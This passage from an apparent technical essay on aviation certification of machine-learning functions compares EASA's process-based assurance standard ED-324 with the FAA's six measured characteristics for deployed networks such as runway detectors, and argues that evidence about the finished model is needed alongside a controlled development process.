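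Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several manufacturers had applied to EASA for certification of AI functions, which they didn't identify, and that the first formal approvals were likely by the end of that year. Neither their paper nor EASA's September 2026 conference paper names an approved camera-based function, its assurance level or the evidence for it. Such an approval may exist, but these documents don't describe one that a runway-detector developer could use as a precedent.

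### Measured performance or controlled development

The authorities and the standards committee disagree about how to weigh the finished network against the process that produced it. The FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. In meetings with industry, the agency has described six characteristics for which it expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence, most of which have a counterpart in learning theory.

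| FAA characteristic | Meaning | Nearest concept in the earlier sections |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | Training or test error |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error in use | True error |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good an output is | Coverage of a prediction region |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | Lipschitz constant or robustness certificate |
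| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Coverage of the ODD |
| Behaviour | Outputs both inside and outside the ODD | Held-out tests and runtime monitoring |

The committee's approach relies more on controlling development and limiting the consequences of errors. Its process sets objectives for each stage that become more demanding as the possible effect on safety grows. The standard treats the model and its data processing as one bounded component and keeps the existing safety assessment of the whole aircraft. A designer can then add conventional software, monitors or a pilot's decision around the network.

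A good argument for this approach is that neither testing nor a generalisation bound can demonstrate the lowest failure rates, and authorities have long approved conventional software without such a demonstration. Even a simple test-set bound depends on good process, because the calculation would not show that a developer had looked at the test images beforehand, labelled them wrongly or installed a different version of the network.

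But the argument is weaker for networks than for conventional software. Reviewers can often spot a fault in code or trace a line of code to an incorrect requirement, but nobody can tell that a runway detector is faulty by reading its weights. The same process can also produce networks that behave differently from one another, as D'Amour and colleagues found. These differences would show up only in evidence about the finished network, such as tests on runways with unusual surroundings.

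The committee's slides show that following a process can't replace measuring performance. The committee describes a deployed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified", but it also equates safety in machine learning with performance thresholds and accepted errors. A detector with a true error of 1 per cent can be "correct" only if its requirement allows that error, and someone has to measure whether the detector meets the requirement. Protective architecture also needs measurement, because a monitor or pilot reduces risk only by the share of failures they catch.

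The FAA is therefore right to insist on evidence about the deployed model, although this evidence is reliable only if a controlled process produced it. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that manufacturers may have to do the certification work twice if the authorities don't agree on a common approach. Until they do, a developer seeking approval from both the FAA and EASA would be wise to keep the full development record that EASA expects and measure the FAA's six characteristics on the inference model.
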